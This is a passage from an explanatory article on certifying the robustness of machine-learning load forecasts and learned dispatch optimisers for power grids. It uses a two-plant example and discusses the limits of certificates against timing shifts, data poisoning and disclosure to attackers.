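Researchers can prove similar bounds for a learned optimiser, which predicts a dispatch schedule. They write the trained neural network as a set of equations and use a conventional solver to find the demand, within a stated range, for which the predicted schedule breaks a limit by the largest amount. In a common type of neural network, each node is either active or inactive, so the problem contains many on-or-off choices, as in unit commitment.

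In the earlier example, a western plant produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour, an eastern one at $50, and the line between them can carry 300 MW. Suppose the solver proves that, for any eastern demand from 340 to 460 MW, the learned schedule never sends more than 325 MW along the line, which is 25 MW over its limit. The operator could retrain the model with a limit of 275 MW, which would replace up to 25 MW of western output with eastern output and cost up to $750 an hour. The operator would then have to repeat the proof, because the retrained model may have a different worst case.

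An exact proof can take too long. Brau and colleagues explain that such checks quickly become harder as the network grows, so recent methods solve a simplified problem that gives a safe but looser bound. A fast check might prove only that the violation is below 60 MW when the true maximum is 25 MW. This matters less for a learned optimiser, because engineers can run the proof once before they use the model, instead of during each dispatch.

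A related calculation applies to any optimiser, learned or conventional. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) looks for the smallest change in demand that leaves the simplified dispatch problem with no workable solution. In the two-plant example, suppose the eastern plant can produce at most 150 MW. Together with 300 MW from the line, that gives the east at most 450 MW, so the problem becomes unsolvable if demand there exceeds the expected 400 MW by more than 50 MW. If the operator has proved that manipulation can hide no more than 40 MW of eastern demand, it knows the running plants can still meet the actual demand, provided the rest of the forecast is right.

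All of these proofs treat the demand figures as given, so the operator needs a bound on the forecast as well as on the optimiser.

### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input. They also point out that each certificate covers only certain kinds of change. For example, many certificates limit the total size of a change, calculated by squaring the individual changes, adding them up and taking the square root. With 24 hourly temperatures, a total of 1 °F allows a change of 1 °F in a single hour, or about 0.2 °F in every hour. An attacker who changes every hour by 1 °F reaches a total of 4.9 °F, well outside the guarantee. In the earlier example, a certificate for a total of 1 °F would guarantee a shift of no more than 73 MW, but this attacker could move the forecast by 360 MW.

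Certificates are also less useful against changes in timing. Suppose a cold front will lower the temperature by 12 °F between 17:00 and 18:00. If an attacker delays the front by an hour, the weather forecast still has a realistic shape, but the 18:00 temperature is 12 °F too high. A certificate for changes of 1 °F doesn't cover this, and with K at 360 MW per °F, one for 12 °F would allow a shift of 4,320 MW, which is too large to be useful. Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about randomised smoothing, whose guarantees may not match the way an attacker would alter energy data over time. A better certificate would cover realistic changes, such as a front that arrives up to two hours early or late.

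These guarantees also largely don't cover data poisoning. A bound on the finished model limits the effect of a backdoor, because a trigger that changes the inputs by no more than ε can't move the forecast by more than K · ε. But poisoned training records can make the forecast wrong even when the inputs are genuine, and the bound doesn't limit that error.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker work out which changes are too small to succeed, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Grid operators could find this difficult because they often publish how they set their reserves. If an operator publishes an allowance of 360 MW for manipulation, attackers learn that they need to cause a shift larger than that.

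Supporters of certification can reply that partial protection is better than none, and that today's certificates are for technical users who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but think that calling them guarantees will make users complacent. The supporters' reply is convincing for an operator that states the budget in plain units, such as 1 °F in any hour, and keeps its other checks, but much less so if a vendor sells a forecast as "certified" without saying which changes the certificate covers.

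Certified forecasting also seems some way from routine use in control rooms. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification had remained at low technology readiness levels. An operator could take a median, add a second weather feed or set a minimum for the schedule much sooner, because none of these measures needs a new kind of model.
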